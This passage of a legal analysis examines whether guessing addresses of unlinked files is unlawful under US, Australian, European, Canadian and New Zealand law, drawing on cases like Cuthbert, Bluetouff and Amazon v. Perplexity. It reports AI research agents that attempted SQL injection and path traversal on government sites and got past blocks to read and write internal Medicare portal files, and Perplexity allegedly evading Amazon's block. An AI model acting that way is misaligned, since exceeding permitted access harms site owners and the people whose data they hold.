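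This is hard to reconcile with Breyer's 2013 ruling against 3Taps, which had also ignored a letter and avoided a block while copying public pages. It also suggests that a visitor to a public page doesn't violate the CFAA merely by ignoring robots.txt.

The ruling is also limited because the judges were deciding only whether to keep a temporary order in place, so hiQ needed only to raise serious questions about the law. Then, in late 2022, a trial judge found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment. A site can therefore win a contract claim even if its hacking claim fails.

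### Does any of this settle the question?

The best argument for someone who opens an unprotected file is that, under *Van Buren* and *hiQ* read together, access is unlawful only if a gate is down, and a server that sends the file to everyone has no gate. The footnote in *Auernheimer* supports this on facts very close to those of a guessed address. Courts also read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour (the rule of lenity), and footnote 8 of *Van Buren* makes it difficult to call the CFAA clear on this point.

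A prosecutor's best reply is that the owners of the LinkedIn profiles had chosen to show them to everyone, and search engines listed them. An unlinked draft is open by mistake, and *hiQ* does not require a court to treat a mistake as a choice. The prosecutor could add that some addresses function as passwords, as the Social Security numbers did in *Phillips*. That argument is serious for an address with 122 random bits but weak for an easily guessed one like march.pdf.

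An American court today would probably find that a single guess at a predictable address does not violate the CFAA if no login protects the file. This prediction is based on the reasoning in other cases, and a court outside the Ninth Circuit could decide differently. The prediction is consistent with *Explorica*, which involved a confidentiality agreement, and *Phillips*, which involved a login.

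The prediction covers most of what agents did on American public websites in 2026, including the Department of Education requests that only tried different years. It doesn't cover the SQL injection attempts, or the Medicare incident if OpenAI described it correctly, because *hiQ* doesn't protect someone who makes a server run commands. The CFAA also requires that someone acted intentionally, which is harder to judge when software picked the address.

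### What prosecutors say they will charge

In May 2022 the Justice Department directed its prosecutors not to charge people under the CFAA for good-faith security research, meaning work done solely to test, investigate or fix a flaw and designed to avoid harm. To charge someone with exceeding authorized access, prosecutors must now show that code or configuration divided the computer into areas, and that the defendant knowingly entered one that was off limits. A division set only by a contract, an employer's policy or a website's terms of service is not enough.

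A folder of drafts on an open server is a separate area in a sense, but the server's configuration doesn't keep anyone out of it. Under the policy, a federal prosecutor would have trouble charging a person who opened it. The exemption for security research probably wouldn't help the operator of an agent that was looking up medicine prices, because the agent wasn't testing security.

Under the policy, the department also treats access as unauthorised if the owner has already expressly withdrawn permission, for example in a letter that the person received and understood. An owner who finds an agent's requests in the server logs might therefore benefit from writing to the operator, though *hiQ* would still be an obstacle for public pages in the Ninth Circuit.

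The policy is part of the department's manual for prosecutors and appears to still be in force as of December 2026. It gives defendants no rights they can enforce, and the department can change it without asking Congress. It also doesn't bind state prosecutors or companies that sue.

In 2021, Josh Renaud, a reporter at the *St. Louis Post-Dispatch*, found that a Missouri state website for looking up teachers' qualifications was sending teachers' Social Security numbers to every visitor. The numbers were in the page's source, the code that a browser turns into what appears on the screen. Anyone can view it with a couple of clicks. Renaud told the state's education department, and the newspaper held the story until the department had removed the data.

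Governor Mike Parson called this hacking and asked a county prosecutor to look into it. State police investigated for months, and the prosecutor declined to bring charges in February 2022, four months after the threat of prosecution began. Emails released in the meantime showed that education officials had at first planned to thank the newspaper. Renaud had read what the server sent him when he opened a public page, without guessing an address.

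### Amazon v. Perplexity

The first appeals ruling on AI agents and the CFAA concerned shopping on Amazon. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser, Comet, with an optional agent called the Assistant. *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc* (Smith, 2026) describes how the agent works. A user asks the Assistant to find something on Amazon. The Assistant takes screenshots of the page in the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. The browser, which runs on the user's computer, then carries out the instructions, often while the user is logged in to an Amazon account.

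Amazon had told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that it would not allow this. PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace* reports that, according to the complaint, Amazon put up a technical block on 19 August 2025 and within 24 hours Perplexity released a version that evaded it. Perplexity disputes that it knowingly changed how the agent identified itself. On 31 October Amazon's lawyer sent a letter, *Demand to Cease and Desist* (Kaba, 2025), demanding that Perplexity stop using agents to "covertly intrude" into Amazon's websites. Amazon sued a few days later under the CFAA and California's equivalent law.

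Amazon had a useful precedent in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016). A company called Power had used Facebook members' accounts, with their consent, to message their friends. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), the Ninth Circuit held that Facebook could withdraw Power's access even though the members had shared their logins, and that Power violated the CFAA by continuing after a cease-and-desist letter.

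On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney ordered Perplexity to keep the Assistant out of Amazon accounts while the case went on. Her main reason, according to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), was that the user's permission could not replace Amazon's. She had called it a close question at the hearing. Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reports that about a week later the Ninth Circuit paused her order until it could hear Perplexity's appeal.

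The appeals court set the order aside on 4 August, without deciding whether the access was authorised. Judge Milan Smith first considered who "accesses" Amazon's servers under the statute. The Supreme Court had explained in *Van Buren* that to access a computer means to enter it, and only the user's browser had communicated with Amazon's servers. Perplexity's servers had received screenshots and sent instructions, which were not enough "by themselves" to count as access. The Act applies to people and organisations, and the Assistant is a tool, so the user was the one accessing Amazon's servers.

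Smith added that Amazon's reading might turn ordinary customers into criminals, since they could be accused of helping Perplexity break in. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group whose description of the technology Smith quoted, called the conclusion legally and technically correct.

The reasoning depends on where the software runs. If Perplexity had run the browser on its own servers, its computers would have contacted Amazon directly, though the user's experience might have been much the same. The decision is also hard to reconcile with *Power Ventures*. Smith responded that the court in 2016 had assumed, without discussion, that Power accessed Facebook. He left open whether Perplexity could be liable on different facts or under other kinds of law.

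Amazon asked the court to rehear the case. MLex's *Amazon asks US appeals court to revisit case against Perplexity AI* (2026) quotes Amazon's warning that the ruling would weaken owners' ability to set terms for "potentially destructive AI agents". The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

Eleven days later, Amazon filed a new version of its complaint in the trial court. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Amazon now relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that evidence from its own servers contradicted. The accusation could matter a good deal because Smith limited his decision to the facts before him. The case appears to be still pending in December 2026, with no final judgment on any claim.

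### What carries over to unlinked files

Amazon's case is very different from one about a guessed address. Comet worked in accounts behind a login, and Amazon had refused permission several times. If the court had ruled on authorisation, its decision would have helped settle how much letters and passwords matter, but it would have offered very little guidance on files that have neither.

The court's definition of access does carry over, and it may be less helpful to agent operators than the result suggests. Perplexity won because a customer had set the task and the customer's computer had sent the requests. The agents that caused trouble in 2026 were mostly different:

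| | Comet on Amazon | Research agents in the 2026 incidents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who set the task? | A customer | Apparently the developer, during training or testing |
| Whose computer contacted the site? | The customer's | The developer's, or an outside service's |
| Was there a login? | Yes | Usually not |
| Had the owner refused? | Yes, repeatedly and in writing | Sometimes, through technical blocks |

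When no customer is involved, the developer is the obvious party to treat as having accessed the site. This is less clear when agents sent requests through urlquery.net or Arquivo.pt, because the computer that contacted the government's server belonged to a scanning service or a web archive whose operators did not know what the agent was looking for. Smith's focus on which computer communicates with the server, read literally, might mean that the service accessed the site. A court could avoid that odd result by treating the service as the developer's tool. Smith asked whether Perplexity had used the Assistant as a tool to gain entry, and answered no only on the facts of that case.

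Smith based his caution about criminal law on the rule of lenity and the Act's original purpose of preventing hacking. Both favor a person who opens an unprotected file at least as much as they favored Perplexity.

Amazon's new approach is harder to apply to guessed addresses. Its customers agreed to its conditions of use when they opened accounts, and Constantin reports that Amazon cited those conditions in September when it blocked Muse, a rival shopping agent from Meta. Someone who guesses the address of an unlinked file usually hasn't agreed to any terms, because the request goes straight to the file and skips any page where the owner might have posted them.

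## What does Australian law mean by restricted data?

Australia's main federal offence of unauthorised access protects only "restricted data", so a prosecutor has to show that something restricted access to the data. An unlinked file with no access control appears to fall outside the definition, even if its owner never meant to publish it.

Under section 478.1 of the Criminal Code, a person commits an offence by causing "unauthorised access to, or modification of, restricted data", if they intend to do so and know that it is unauthorised. The maximum penalty is two years in prison. Data held in a computer is restricted if "access is restricted by an access control system" that is "associated with a function of the computer".

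New South Wales and Victoria have almost the same offence. Mondaq's *Criminal prosecution of accessing restricted data in New South Wales* and Criminal Solicitors Melbourne's *Unauthorised Access to or Modification of Restricted Data* reproduce the two provisions, which use the same phrases in their definitions and carry the same maximum sentence of two years.

None of the three laws defines "access control system". MK Law Firm's *Unauthorised Access to or Modification of Restricted Data* gives passwords and encryption as examples. An older Australian parliamentary committee report labels the federal offence "Hacking password protected data". Neither source binds a court, but both suggest that lawyers and legislators usually have something like a login in mind.

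A guilty plea can leave the meaning of "restricted data" untested. In *CDPP v TK* (2018), in the Children's Court of Victoria, a young person pleaded guilty to charges under section 478.1 and another section for accessing a large American company's network, so the prosecutor didn't have to prove that the network had an access control system.

### Where the case against a guesser fails

Suppose a statistics office uploads next month's figures to an open folder, and someone guesses the address and opens the file. Under the Code, access includes any output of data from a computer, so the guesser has accessed the file once the server sends it.

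The guesser must also have caused the access. Armstrong Legal explains that in New South Wales a person causes access if their conduct substantially contributes to it, and the federal rule is the same. This matters for the agents that reached websites through urlquery.net or a web archive, because an Australian court could find that whoever asked for the page caused the access even if the archive's computer sent the request.

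Next, the access must be unauthorised, meaning the person was not entitled to it. Armstrong Legal says that courts in New South Wales generally look at policy documents to decide this, especially when the person was at work. A police code of conduct, for example, sets out which files officers may open. A stranger on the internet has no such document, and the closest substitute might be a release date announced on the office's website. Kerr and Grimmelmann would disagree about how much that date should count.

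But even if the prosecutor won that argument, the case could still fail because nothing restricted access to the file. The same is true for the journalist with the budget papers, who may know that the government would object. Without an access control system, there is no restricted data and so no offence under section 478.1. This is close to the result Kerr wants from American courts.

The definition requires an access control system that restricts access to the data in question, so it isn't enough that the computer has one. Every server has an access control system of some kind, since its operating system records which users may read each file, but the settings for a file in a public folder let everyone read it.

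A folder's list of file names may be restricted data even though anyone who knows a file's name can open that file. Many owners configure their servers to refuse requests for the list, and that refusal could be enough to make it restricted data.

### Four doubtful cases

**Bot protection.** A CAPTCHA blocks some visitors and is part of how the website works. However, it lets in any person who solves the puzzle, so it seems odd to call the page behind it restricted. A court could reasonably decide either way, though the owner's argument is stronger if the site also blocks a particular visitor. Robots.txt is an easier case because it doesn't block anyone.

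**A form that limits queries.** Anyone can see the tables that a public reporting form produces. Visitors usually cannot reach the program behind the form, its settings or any underlying records, because the server sends only what the program returns. The owner could argue that this arrangement is an access control system. The defence could answer that the form never checks users' identities, and that a short menu limits what a program can do without controlling who has access. The owner's argument seems stronger for files that the server's settings keep from all outsiders than for a table that the form would produce if someone typed in a year missing from the menu.

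**An unguessable link.** If a service creates a random key for each shared folder, checks it on every request and lets the owner cancel it, the service looks very much like an access control system. A file that merely has a long random name is harder to classify, because the server treats it the same way as a file named march.pdf. Queensland's offence might suit links with random file names better. It protects a "restricted computer", which the Crime and Corruption Commission's *Operation Impala Exhibit 11 Section 408E Criminal Code Computer hacking and misuse* defines partly as one that people need a device or code to use. The person in control must also withhold the code or take steps to withhold it, and someone who sends a random link to only two colleagues is arguably doing that.

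A staging site, which is a test copy of a website, contains no restricted data if it has no login or other block, even if its address includes the word "test". If the server refuses every request from outside the office network, the data on it probably is restricted. That could be true even if the same figures are on the main site, because the definition concerns data held in a particular computer.

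Some sites have a login page but leave the files behind it open to anyone who has their addresses, as Optical Center did with its invoices. The login doesn't restrict access to those files, though the owner would say it does. A court would have to stretch the definition of restricted data to convict someone who opened them without logging in.

### Federal offences that cover other data

Kingston Fox Lawyers' *Cybercrime Series Part 2* explains that the Code divides computer offences into "serious" offences and others, and that section 478.1 is in the second group. For a serious offence, the prosecutor doesn't have to prove that the data was restricted, but does have to prove something else.

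| Section | What the person does | What else the prosecutor must prove | Maximum penalty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 477.1 | Gets or changes any data without authorisation, or impairs electronic communication | Intent to commit or help with another serious offence | The same as for the intended offence |
| 477.2 | Changes data without authorisation | Knowledge that the change was unauthorised, and at least recklessness about impairing data | 10 years |
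| 477.3 | Impairs electronic communication, for example by flooding a server | Knowledge that this was unauthorised | 10 years |

The first offence could apply to someone who guesses an address. Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 477.1 Criminal Code Act 1995* lists its elements, which cover data held in any computer, whether or not an access control system protects it. Someone who opened the statistics office's figures early to trade on them illegally might therefore commit this offence, if the access was unauthorised. An agent looking up medicine spending for a research task isn't covered, because nobody has suggested that it was preparing another crime.

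### Did the Medicare agent reach restricted data?

The portal held at least two kinds of data, and whether the data was restricted may depend on the kind. If Martin is right that guest access signed in every visitor automatically, the published statistics weren't restricted, because the login didn't keep anyone out.

The program files and settings are more likely to be restricted data. Services Australia didn't offer them to visitors, and according to OpenAI, the agent got them only by making the server carry out instructions. Whatever normally kept visitors away from those files could count as an access control system, but neither the agency nor OpenAI has publicly described it in enough detail to be sure.

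A defence lawyer would cite OpenAI's notice to show that the agent needed no "private account or password", while a prosecutor would use it to point to the internal files. The prosecutor would also point to the test file, because the Code treats adding data as modifying it. The definition of restricted data sets no minimum strength for the protection, so data behind a weak password is still restricted. Jason Kwon's statement to the parliamentary committee that the breach was "not super-sophisticated", reported by Information Age, therefore matters little here.

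Albanese said the blocks were telling the agent "no", but they would show that the data was restricted only if at least one of them protected the internal files.

| Element | What supports it | What remains uncertain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Access or modification | OpenAI says its model read internal files and created one; Services Australia confirmed the vulnerability | How many files the agent wrote |
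| Lack of authorisation | OpenAI's apology acknowledges unauthorised access to government websites | Little, for the internal files |
| Restricted data | The internal files were not meant for visitors | Whether an access control system protected them |
| Intention and knowledge | The agent's steps look deliberate | Whose intention and knowledge would count |

The last row is probably the hardest for a prosecutor to prove. OpenAI's security team documented the incident almost two months after it happened, and there is no public evidence that anyone at the company knew about it at the time.

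Information Age's *Experts say OpenAI should be charged for Medicare attack* (2026) quotes only one lawyer, Blaine Hattie, a principal at Sutton Laurence King Lawyers, and he was much more cautious than the headline. He named the restricted data offence as a relevant example but said he could not tell whether anyone had committed an offence. He called AI agents "a poor fit for offences of this kind" because an agent is not a legal person and can't hold intent or knowledge. A prosecutor would have to prove the intention or knowledge of the person or company that deployed the agent, which he expected to be very difficult.

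Toby Walsh, an AI scientist at the University of New South Wales, said Australia "ought to be prosecuting the company" and that its officers should be held accountable. Dana McKay, a computing academic at RMIT University in Melbourne, thought that leaving the hack unchallenged would set a poor precedent. Their views about what OpenAI deserves don't conflict with Hattie's doubts about what a prosecutor could prove.

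### What about the state bodies and AIHW?

Information Age reports that OpenAI has confirmed its agents accessed data within at least five federal and state websites. That doesn't establish any offence. Officials and journalists often describe the data on such sites as "non-public", but the term doesn't appear in the definition of restricted data. A draft report in an open folder isn't legally restricted, even though it is non-public in the ordinary sense.

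The public accounts don't say what, if anything, controlled access at the New South Wales crime statistics bureau, the same state's fire data application or Victoria's health department. If the agents opened pages that the servers would have sent to anyone, there was no offence under either state's law. If they got past a login, there might have been an offence, though the same difficulty about knowledge would apply.

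Prosecutors in New South Wales also have only 12 months to start proceedings for the state offence, according to Mondaq. If an agent reached the two state sites in June 2026, when another got into the Medicare portal, the deadline would be June 2027. The federal offence in section 478.1 could apply to state computers as well. Even the limits on that offence described in the older parliamentary report would have allowed charges over conduct carried out through a telecommunications service.

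The workbook on AIHW's pre-production site was apparently open to anyone, so it probably wasn't restricted data. The attempts to hack AIHW's chart site could be more serious because the Code also punishes attempts. But a prosecutor would need to show what the agents were trying to reach and who intended it.

### The official response

When Prime Minister Albanese announced the incident on 24 September, he set up a taskforce to carry out an urgent review. His department led it, with help from the Australian Signals Directorate, Services Australia and other agencies. He also said the government would seek urgent advice on whether anyone had committed an offence and whether to refer the matter to the Australian Federal Police. He told reporters there would "obviously be legal consequences".

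The government seems to have doubted the existing law from the beginning. In its *Terms of Reference*, the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet asked the review to consider, among other things, whether current offences and penalties were enough to deter incidents of this kind.

Albanese also referred the incident to parliament's Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which questioned OpenAI on 6 October. Kwon said the company had delayed telling those affected because it wanted to understand more of the facts, and that it had since learned to give notice even with partial information. He agreed that Services Australia might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The government was then still considering whether the agent's actions had broken Australian law.

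On 10 November the government accepted all 18 recommendations of the rapid review but did not publish the full report. Albanese suggested this was for national security reasons. When a reporter asked him whether OpenAI had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he did not answer directly, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government does not appear to have announced a police referral or the result of the legal advice by early December. This could mean the advice was unfavourable, or just that officials hadn't finished.

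The review's third recommendation is that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). This is softer than the summary in The Queenslander's *AI safety watchdog to be set up after Medicare breach* (2026), which lists mandatory incident reporting among the recommendations. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) points out that the published review does not itself create a duty to report.

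Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled documents on 23 November that help explain the interest in reporting rules. OpenAI sent its notice at 2.42 am on a Thursday to an inbox for security tip-offs from the public. Information Age found that staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and that the prime minister's office heard about the incident only after nine days. A reporting deadline for AI companies would have dealt with the delay of about a month before OpenAI sent the email, but the government also lost time after receiving it.

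The government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. The New Indian Express' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator would enforce standards on every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. The regulator could penalise companies that do not quickly report cyber security incidents to the government or that refuse independent checks of their models.

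The review also suggested options for changing the criminal law, including a "failure to prevent" offence. This would apply to a company if a model it developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company hadn't taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue they "didn't know the computer was loaded". His remark is about knowledge, which is also the problem Hattie identified. The published proposals don't appear to include a new definition of restricted data.

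A failure-to-prevent offence might not need a definition of restricted data. If parliament creates one, whether it covers an agent that opens an unlinked file will depend largely on what counts as "harmful conduct". An agent that downloads last year's prescription figures from an open folder has hardly harmed anyone, but one that downloads a list of patients from the same folder might have, even though neither file is restricted data.

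## How have Europe, Canada and New Zealand treated people who guessed addresses?

Germany's law on illegal access, like Australia's, covers only data that someone has specially protected. Britain's has no such condition, so a guess that is legal in Germany might be an offence in Britain. The difference has mattered less in practice than the wording of the laws suggests. Six well-known cases from Sweden, Britain, France, Canada and New Zealand led to two convictions, and neither defendant had simply guessed the name of an open file.

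### What the laws require

The Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on cybercrime, requires its members to punish intentional access to a computer system "without right". According to the text reproduced by the Council of Europe, members may limit the offence to cases where the offender infringed security measures.

The EU put that condition into its minimum standard in 2013. Article 3 of Directive 2013/40 requires member states to punish intentional access without right when someone commits it "by infringing a security measure", at least in cases that are not minor. The EU's previous rule, from 2005, had left the condition to each country, and the journal article *Illegal access to information systems and the Directive 2013/40/EU* identifies the new wording as a change. Because the directive is only a minimum, a country can still punish people who gain access without infringing a security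 measure.

Section 202a of Germany's criminal code applies only if the data were not intended for the offender and were "especially protected against unauthorised access", and the offender circumvented that protection. In 2021 the security researcher Lilith Wittmann found that a canvassing app used by the Christian Democrats exposed the personal details of thousands of campaign workers. The party reported her to the police and later apologised, and Berlin prosecutors closed the case because nothing had protected the data. But in January 2024 a court in Jülich fined a programmer €3,000 for getting past a database's password protection, even though he had found the password unencrypted inside a software company's program.

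In Britain, under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing "a computer to perform any function with intent to secure access" to data, if they know the access is unauthorised. The person does not have to succeed, and the section does not mention security measures. Under another section, access is unauthorised if the person has neither the right to control it nor the consent of someone who does. That section does not specify how a website's owner gives consent, so British lawyers can have the same argument about unlinked files as Kerr and Grimmelmann.

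In France, it is an offence to fraudulently enter a data-processing system and a separate offence to fraudulently remain in one, so someone who gets in innocently can still commit an offence by staying.

| Law | Must the person get past a security measure? | State of mind | Longest basic prison term |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany, section 202a | Yes | Intent | 3 years |
| France, article 323-1 | No | Acting "fraudulently", which in effect means knowing one has no right | 3 years |
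| UK, section 1 | No | Knowledge that the access is unauthorised | 2 years |
| Sweden, unlawful data access | No | Intent | 2 years |
| Canada, section 342.1 | No | Acting "fraudulently and without colour of right" | 10 years |
| New Zealand, section 252 | No | Knowledge that the access is unauthorised, or recklessness about it | 2 years |

In Canada, someone who sincerely thinks a website's files are public has a defence even if the owner disagrees, because they have "colour of right", an honest belief that they are entitled to do something. New Zealand's test is the harshest of these on careless guessers, because someone who opens a file despite suspecting it is off limits may be reckless.

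### A £30 donation

On 31 December 2004, Daniel Cuthbert, a computer security consultant in London, donated £30 through a website collecting for victims of the Indian Ocean tsunami. He didn't get the confirmation he expected and worried that the site was a fake set up to steal card details. To check, he added "../../../" to the address in his browser. Each "../" is an instruction to go up one folder on the server. This technique, called path traversal, is the one that agents tried on the University of New Mexico's digital library in 2026.

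The site was genuine. The request got him nothing, but it set off an alarm at BT, the telecoms company that ran the donation system, and police arrested him. At first he gave them a different account of what he had done, which later counted against him.

In October 2005 a London magistrates' court convicted Cuthbert under section 1, fined him £400 and ordered him to pay £600 in costs. The judge, Quentin Purdy, accepted that Cuthbert had meant no harm and expressed considerable regret at having to convict him. But section 1 has no exception for good motives or for failing to get any data.

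What Cuthbert typed was evidence of what he knew, because an ordinary donor has no reason to request files outside a server's public folder, and a security consultant could hardly claim not to know what the dots did. By contrast, someone who changes "March" to "April" in the name of a report stays inside the folder that the owner opened to the public. *Cuthbert* is therefore a poor precedent for prosecuting people who guess file names, though a rather good one for prosecuting failed attempts at path traversal. As a magistrates' decision, it doesn't bind other courts.

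### The blogger who saw a login page

In August 2012, a Google search led Olivier Laurelli, a French blogger known as Bluetouff, to documents belonging to ANSES, the national agency for food, environmental and workplace safety. He didn't have to guess an address. The documents were on the agency's extranet, a site for staff and outside partners, but anyone could download them. Laurelli downloaded about 8,000 files. ANSES found out after Reflets, a news site he had co-founded, used some of the material in an article. The agency then reported an intrusion to the police.

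A criminal court in Créteil acquitted him in April 2013, largely because the agency had left the files unprotected. The prosecutor appealed, and in February 2014 the Paris appeal court judged his initial access separately from what he did afterwards.

The court acquitted him of fraudulently entering the system. He had got in through a fault in the extranet's login, which ANSES admitted. But Laurelli had told investigators that he then went up through the folders to the extranet's home page and saw that it asked for a username and password. The court held that he knew from then on that the system was supposed to be closed, and that he had fraudulently remained in it. It also convicted him of stealing the data by copying it, and fined him €3,000. The Cour de cassation, France's highest criminal court, upheld the judgment on 20 May 2015.

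In 2002, however, the Paris appeal court had acquitted Antoine Champagne, a journalist who used an ordinary browser to reach customers' details on the website of Tati, a discount retailer. The court reasoned that unprotected parts of a website count as non-confidential unless there is an obstacle or an indication to the contrary. The two decisions are reasonably consistent, because only Laurelli had seen such an indication.

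The reasoning in *Bluetouff* has the advantage of not punishing people for where a search engine sends them. I still think the result is harsh if the login page is the only evidence, and many French commentators called it harsh at the time.

The result is still harsh, because a login on the home page is weak evidence about files that the login doesn't cover. Many organisations keep a members' area and a public folder on the same server. The case also relied heavily on Laurelli's own account. Someone who never looked at the home page, or never mentioned it, might well have avoided conviction. In Germany, section 202a would probably not have applied because he hadn't circumvented anything, and a prosecutor in Australia would have had much the same problem.

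### Would newer protections have helped them?

Some countries have begun to protect people who look for security flaws in good faith. Since 2023, Belgium has let them test systems without the owner's permission if they promptly report what they find and meet other conditions. In December 2025, Portugal added an exemption for researchers who aim only to find and report flaws, and who promptly delete any data they obtained once the owner has fixed the problem. A 2024 German draft law would have amended section 202a similarly, but the governing coalition collapsed before parliament could pass it.

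Britain's security minister, Dan Jarvis, promised researchers a statutory defence on 3 December 2025, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act* (2025). By the following May the plan looked much narrower. The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one* cited sources briefed on the plan, who said it would cover only the scanning of internet-facing systems. Researchers would have to stop as soon as they identified a flaw, without confirming that it was real. They would also need British nationality and an accreditation that only about 300 people held. The Home Office said it was still refining the proposal.

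Cuthbert would have needed that accreditation, and a court might have decided that path traversal goes beyond scanning. None of these exemptions would have helped Laurelli, because he was collecting documents, not testing security. The same is true of an AI agent looking up statistics. The British plan was unclear even for agents that do test security. It would have required accredited researchers to do the work personally, and The Record reported that the government had not addressed whether an AI system's activity could qualify.

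### Three accusations of hacking

Intentia, a Swedish software company, uploaded its third-quarter results to its web server on 24 October 2002, before it had announced them or linked to them. A Reuters journalist worked out the address from those of earlier reports, and Reuters published the figures. Intentia said that someone had broken into its systems. It traced the access to Reuters and complained to the police. Reuters replied that the report had been on a public website. Under Swedish law, access could be unlawful even if no one had bypassed a security measure, so a prosecutor could at least have argued that this access was, but Reuters never faced charges.

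The person accused in Nova Scotia faced worse consequences. In March 2018 a 19-year-old in Halifax was searching the Canadian province's freedom of information website for documents about a teachers' labour dispute. He noticed that each document's address ended in a number, and wrote a short program to download the documents in order. It collected about 7,000. Most were meant for the public, but roughly 250 contained sensitive personal information, because the site also held officials' replies to people who had asked for their own records.

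The province discovered the problem in April, when an employee mistyped an address and a private document came up. Premier Stephen McNeil described the information as stolen. Police searched the teenager's family home and arrested him on suspicion of unauthorised use of a computer, which carries up to ten years in prison. The teenager said he had assumed that everything on a freedom of information site was public. In May the police said they had no grounds to charge him. Reviews by the province's auditor general and its privacy commissioner, published in January 2019, blamed the government for failing to check the site's security properly before launching it.

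His explanation was believable because of the kind of site he used, but someone who downloads thousands of numbered invoices from an optician's site can't plausibly claim to have thought they were public records.

In New Zealand, the opposition National Party published details of the 2019 Budget on 28 May, two days early. That evening Gabriel Makhlouf, the head of the Treasury, said its systems had been "deliberately and systematically hacked" and referred the matter to the police. The next day he compared the attack to someone repeatedly striking a bolt on a door until it broke.

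The supposed attacks were searches on the Treasury's public website. Treasury staff had been preparing the Budget pages on a copy of the site. Outsiders couldn't open the copy, but the public site's search tool had indexed it. Anyone who searched for the right phrases, such as the heading of a spending table with the new Budget year in it, saw short extracts in the results. The Treasury counted about 2,000 searches over 48 hours. By the morning of the Budget, the police had advised that the searches did not appear to be unlawful, and National's leader, Simon Bridges, showed reporters how his staff had done them. An official inquiry later found that Makhlouf had acted in good faith but had not behaved reasonably in how he described the searches.

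National's staff guessed search terms instead of addresses, but their method was otherwise close to enumeration. Each search returned only a few lines, so they saw less than they would have by opening a file.

### The British Budget forecast

The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) is the independent body that forecasts Britain's public finances. It publishes its main report when the chancellor finishes the Budget speech, because the forecast contains the Budget's measures and can move markets. On 26 November 2025, outsiders opened the report about an hour before the speech began, a real case like the example of the journalist who finds the budget papers at a guessed address.

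The file was called OBR_Economic_and_fiscal_outlook_November_2025.pdf. Holyrood's *OBR calls in cyber expert over leaked budget analysis* explains that anyone could get its address by replacing "March" with "November" in the previous report's address.

Somebody began requesting the Office for Budget Responsibility's (OBR) *Economic and Fiscal Outlook* the day before it was uploaded. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre examined the server logs, and its *Early access to OBR Economic and Fiscal Outlook* (2026) counts 534 requests for the file before it existed on the server. Of these, 520 came from four IP addresses at one internet provider and carried the same unusual browser description. They arrived every 60 to 90 seconds, with two breaks of several hours, so a program almost certainly sent them. The OBR's web developer began uploading documents at about 11.30 am, and one of the four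 IP addresses received the complete file at 11.35 and 17 seconds.

The server had sent the file 13 times by the time Reuters published the first figures at 11.41. The address then spread through social media and messaging apps. Staff tried to take the report down, but the site was overloaded. When they turned on password protection just after noon, people could still get the file, possibly because an outside network was serving stored copies. The developer renamed the file at 12.07, but stored copies kept reaching some visitors for another four hours.

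The OBR first called the release a "technical error". The chancellor, Rachel Reeves, blamed the OBR, while her Conservative opponent Mel Stride said the leak "may indeed constitute a criminal act", according to Civil Service World's *Budget 2025* (2025). The OBR's chair, Richard Hughes, told reporters that "an external person" had been able to open a link. Unlike New Zealand's Treasury, the OBR did not claim to have been hacked.

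The OBR's own inquiry reported five days later. Ciaran Martin, the former NCSC head who later doubted that the Medicare incident should be called a hack, advised the inquiry. It found no evidence of hostile cyber activity and called the release the worst failure in the OBR's 15-year history. According to a passage quoted by The Stack, staff knew outsiders could guess the address but assumed the website's software would keep the file closed until publication. Two configuration errors left it accessible. Hughes resigned the day the inquiry reported.

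The inquiry found 43 early downloads, but it had only some of the logs. The OBR had to request the rest through the company that hosted its website, and with those the NCSC found at least 24,701 early downloads. HM Treasury's *Budget Information Security Review* (2026) describes all of these as full downloads, though the NCSC's own breakdown suggests that about 22,400 were full and the rest partial.

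The NCSC found that the March 2025 forecast, like November's, had been accessed early, with 16 successful requests while the chancellor was still speaking. Reuters has said it opened that report early, and its alerts from the day support this. HM Treasury found no sign that anyone at the OBR or the Treasury had noticed. It thinks one person or organisation was probably behind November's 520 automated requests, but the logs don't show who.

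Could that person have committed an offence under section 1? Each request made a computer perform a function, and even the failures would count if the person was trying to get access they knew was unauthorised. The OBR had not agreed to let anyone read the forecast before the speech, and people who follow Budgets closely know when it comes out. In the person's defence, a program that checks an address every minute is also a sensible way to be first to an official publication. Its owner might have believed that once the file was on the public site, the OBR had released it. That defence seems the stronger one to me-

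 though no British court has tested it on facts like these.

A Liberal Democrat MP asked whether the attempts might have been criminal. The minister, James Murray, did not answer directly, according to Hansard's *Office for Budget Responsibility Forecasts* (2025). Nobody appears to have been charged since. The Financial Conduct Authority reviewed the evidence and found "no basis for further action" on market abuse, which it polices, according to the Treasury Committee's *Correspondence from FCA on information handling, dated 6 July 2026* (2026).

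### Why two convictions and four failures to charge?

Owners tend to suspect hacking when they see many requests. New Zealand's Treasury saw 2,000 and Nova Scotia saw 7,000 downloads, and either could look like an attack in a log. Once investigators worked out what each request was for, they found little to support the accusation. In ANSES's case, the courts rejected the claim of a break-in but punished what followed. Only BT's alarm led to a conviction for the request itself.

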